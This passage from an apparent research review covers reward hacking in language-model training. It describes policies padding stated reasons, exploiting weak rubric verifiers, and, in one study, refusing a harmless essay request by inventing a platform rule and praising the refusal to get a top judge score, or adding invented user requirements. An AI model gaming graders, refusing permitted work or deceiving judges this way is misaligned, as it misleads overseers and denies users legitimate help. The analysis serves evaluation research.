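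The close fit is limited evidence for the formula, because the researchers fitted it to these same runs and did this version of the audit only after training had finished. Repeating the experiment with different software and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, was a stronger test. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten new comparisons, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. In the first of these comparisons, the formula predicted 0.311 and the damage was 0.084. Changing the number of trainable weights, the numerical precision and the amount of training didn't explain the difference. In one repeat, the outcome-only verifier did as much damage as the sufficiency verifier, so it is less harmless than a stalled run suggests.

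The audit can warn that a verifier is vulnerable to padding, but it can't predict how much harm will follow. It also doesn't examine the policy. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tracked how often policies exploited known loopholes in language-model judges. In one run, the policy wrote only 5 responses of the relevant kinds in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never became common. A developer would therefore need to check what the policy already writes as well as what the verifier accepts.

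A score can be computed exactly and still measure the wrong thing. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on 80 decisions by real access policies, the model that had learned to pad got the highest average, 0.779. The two models trained on the exact scorer got 0.740 and 0.745. These differences are within the margin of error, but the score clearly didn't expose the padding. The padding model mentioned nearly every relevant feature, and padding lowers precision only slightly in gates with few irrelevant features. *Procedure without Judgment* reports padding even with an error-free verifier, when the reward gave too much weight to sufficiency.

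The method works only because the rules are simple and the possible requests can be listed. Arunkumar and colleagues trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, and several of their results come from a single run. The experiment is strong evidence that a policy can learn to pad its stated reasons, but weaker evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

### Judges that took no part in training

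Few tasks can be scored exactly, so researchers more often grade the outputs with models that the policy never trained against. Two of the most detailed such studies focus on responses to general requests rather than chains of thought.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) trained policies to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as naming at least three symptoms. During training, a single verifier, either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong), decided which criteria a response met. Three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, later judged the same responses against the same rubrics.

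To measure exploitation, the researchers compared versions of the policy saved 25 steps apart. They took the criteria that the training verifier credited in the newer version but not in the older one, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the new credits are worth 10 points and the three judges unanimously reject credits worth 4 points, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits separates what the model is currently learning in training from mistakes about the original model.

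With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did about the same on medical questions with the weak verifier, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't finding more exploits, because the verifier's mistakes make up a larger share of new credits as the policy runs out of genuine improvements. But performance on a separate test also got worse. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the figure in the paper's text is a quarter. The policy trained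 with the strong verifier finished at 31.6%. Each setting had only one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The three judges are also an imperfect standard. The researchers compared their verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using a measure of agreement where 100 is a perfect match. The judges' unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 on medical responses and 80.3 on science ones. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, so when it disagrees with the panel, there is little reason to assume the panel is right. The weak verifier scored 76.3 and 74.5, so the evidence that it was being exploited is stronger.

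The same study offers a check that needs no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much the probability the policy assigns to that text drops when the rubric is removed. The drop shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without the rubric. In every run, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising long after that.

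### When the rubric is the problem

Judges that use the same rubric as the reward can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. The researchers therefore had the three judges compare medical responses from the original model and the policy trained with the strong verifier, once with the rubric and once without it. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

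The responses had nearly tripled in length. Without the rubric, the judges rated them more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. The policy could therefore earn credit by adding material, and the reward did little to discourage irrelevant or wrong material. The policy that padded its explanations for the sufficiency verifier had found much the same strategy.

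### A refusal that scored nine out of ten

A policy can also fool a separate judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They had it score responses to general instructions from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges output a score directly, while others were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained policies with each judge as the reward and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

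With the direct judges, the training reward approached its maximum while gpt-oss-120b's scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and KL penalties of several strengths didn't prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. This would normally be strong evidence of success, especially as gpt-oss-120b is much larger than the judges that supplied the reward. The improvement was slow for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then very fast, so Liu and colleagues looked at the outputs of the best policy, which was trained from Llama-3.1-8B.

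The policy model was asked to write at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. It refused, saying that the platform's rules forbade it to write text. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and made up a rule against essays, personal development plans and questions about habits. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, believed the invented rule and gave the response 9 out of 9. The policy model used this strategy consistently in the 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues read.

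The judge's prompt already included a warning to look for text written to get a high score. Liu and colleagues tried several more changes to the prompt, some aimed at this exact pattern, but none worked.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, nearly matching OpenAI's o3 on both. This second policy had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request and then meet them. GPT-4.1 treated these as the user's own and marked the baseline's response down for missing them.

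So the policies scored highly by fooling judges, not by giving better responses. This may be partly because gpt-oss-120b was less independent than it seemed. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the resulting policies fooled only the judge they had trained against. The judges that did learn from its reasoning may have picked up its weaknesses too, so that a policy that found a flaw in the small judge had also found one in the large judge. But the strategies also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. Using judges from several companies helps only if they make different mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces hacking without eliminating it, partly because the models share errors.

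A separate judge is therefore more informative when its scores fall than when they rise. If its scores fall while the reward rises, the policy has probably learned something specific to its training judge. If both rise, the policy may have improved or may have found a weakness that the judges share, and someone has to read the outputs to tell which. Reading worked well here because refusing to write about good habits is obviously a bad response. One unsound step in thousands of tokens of mathematics would be much harder to spot.
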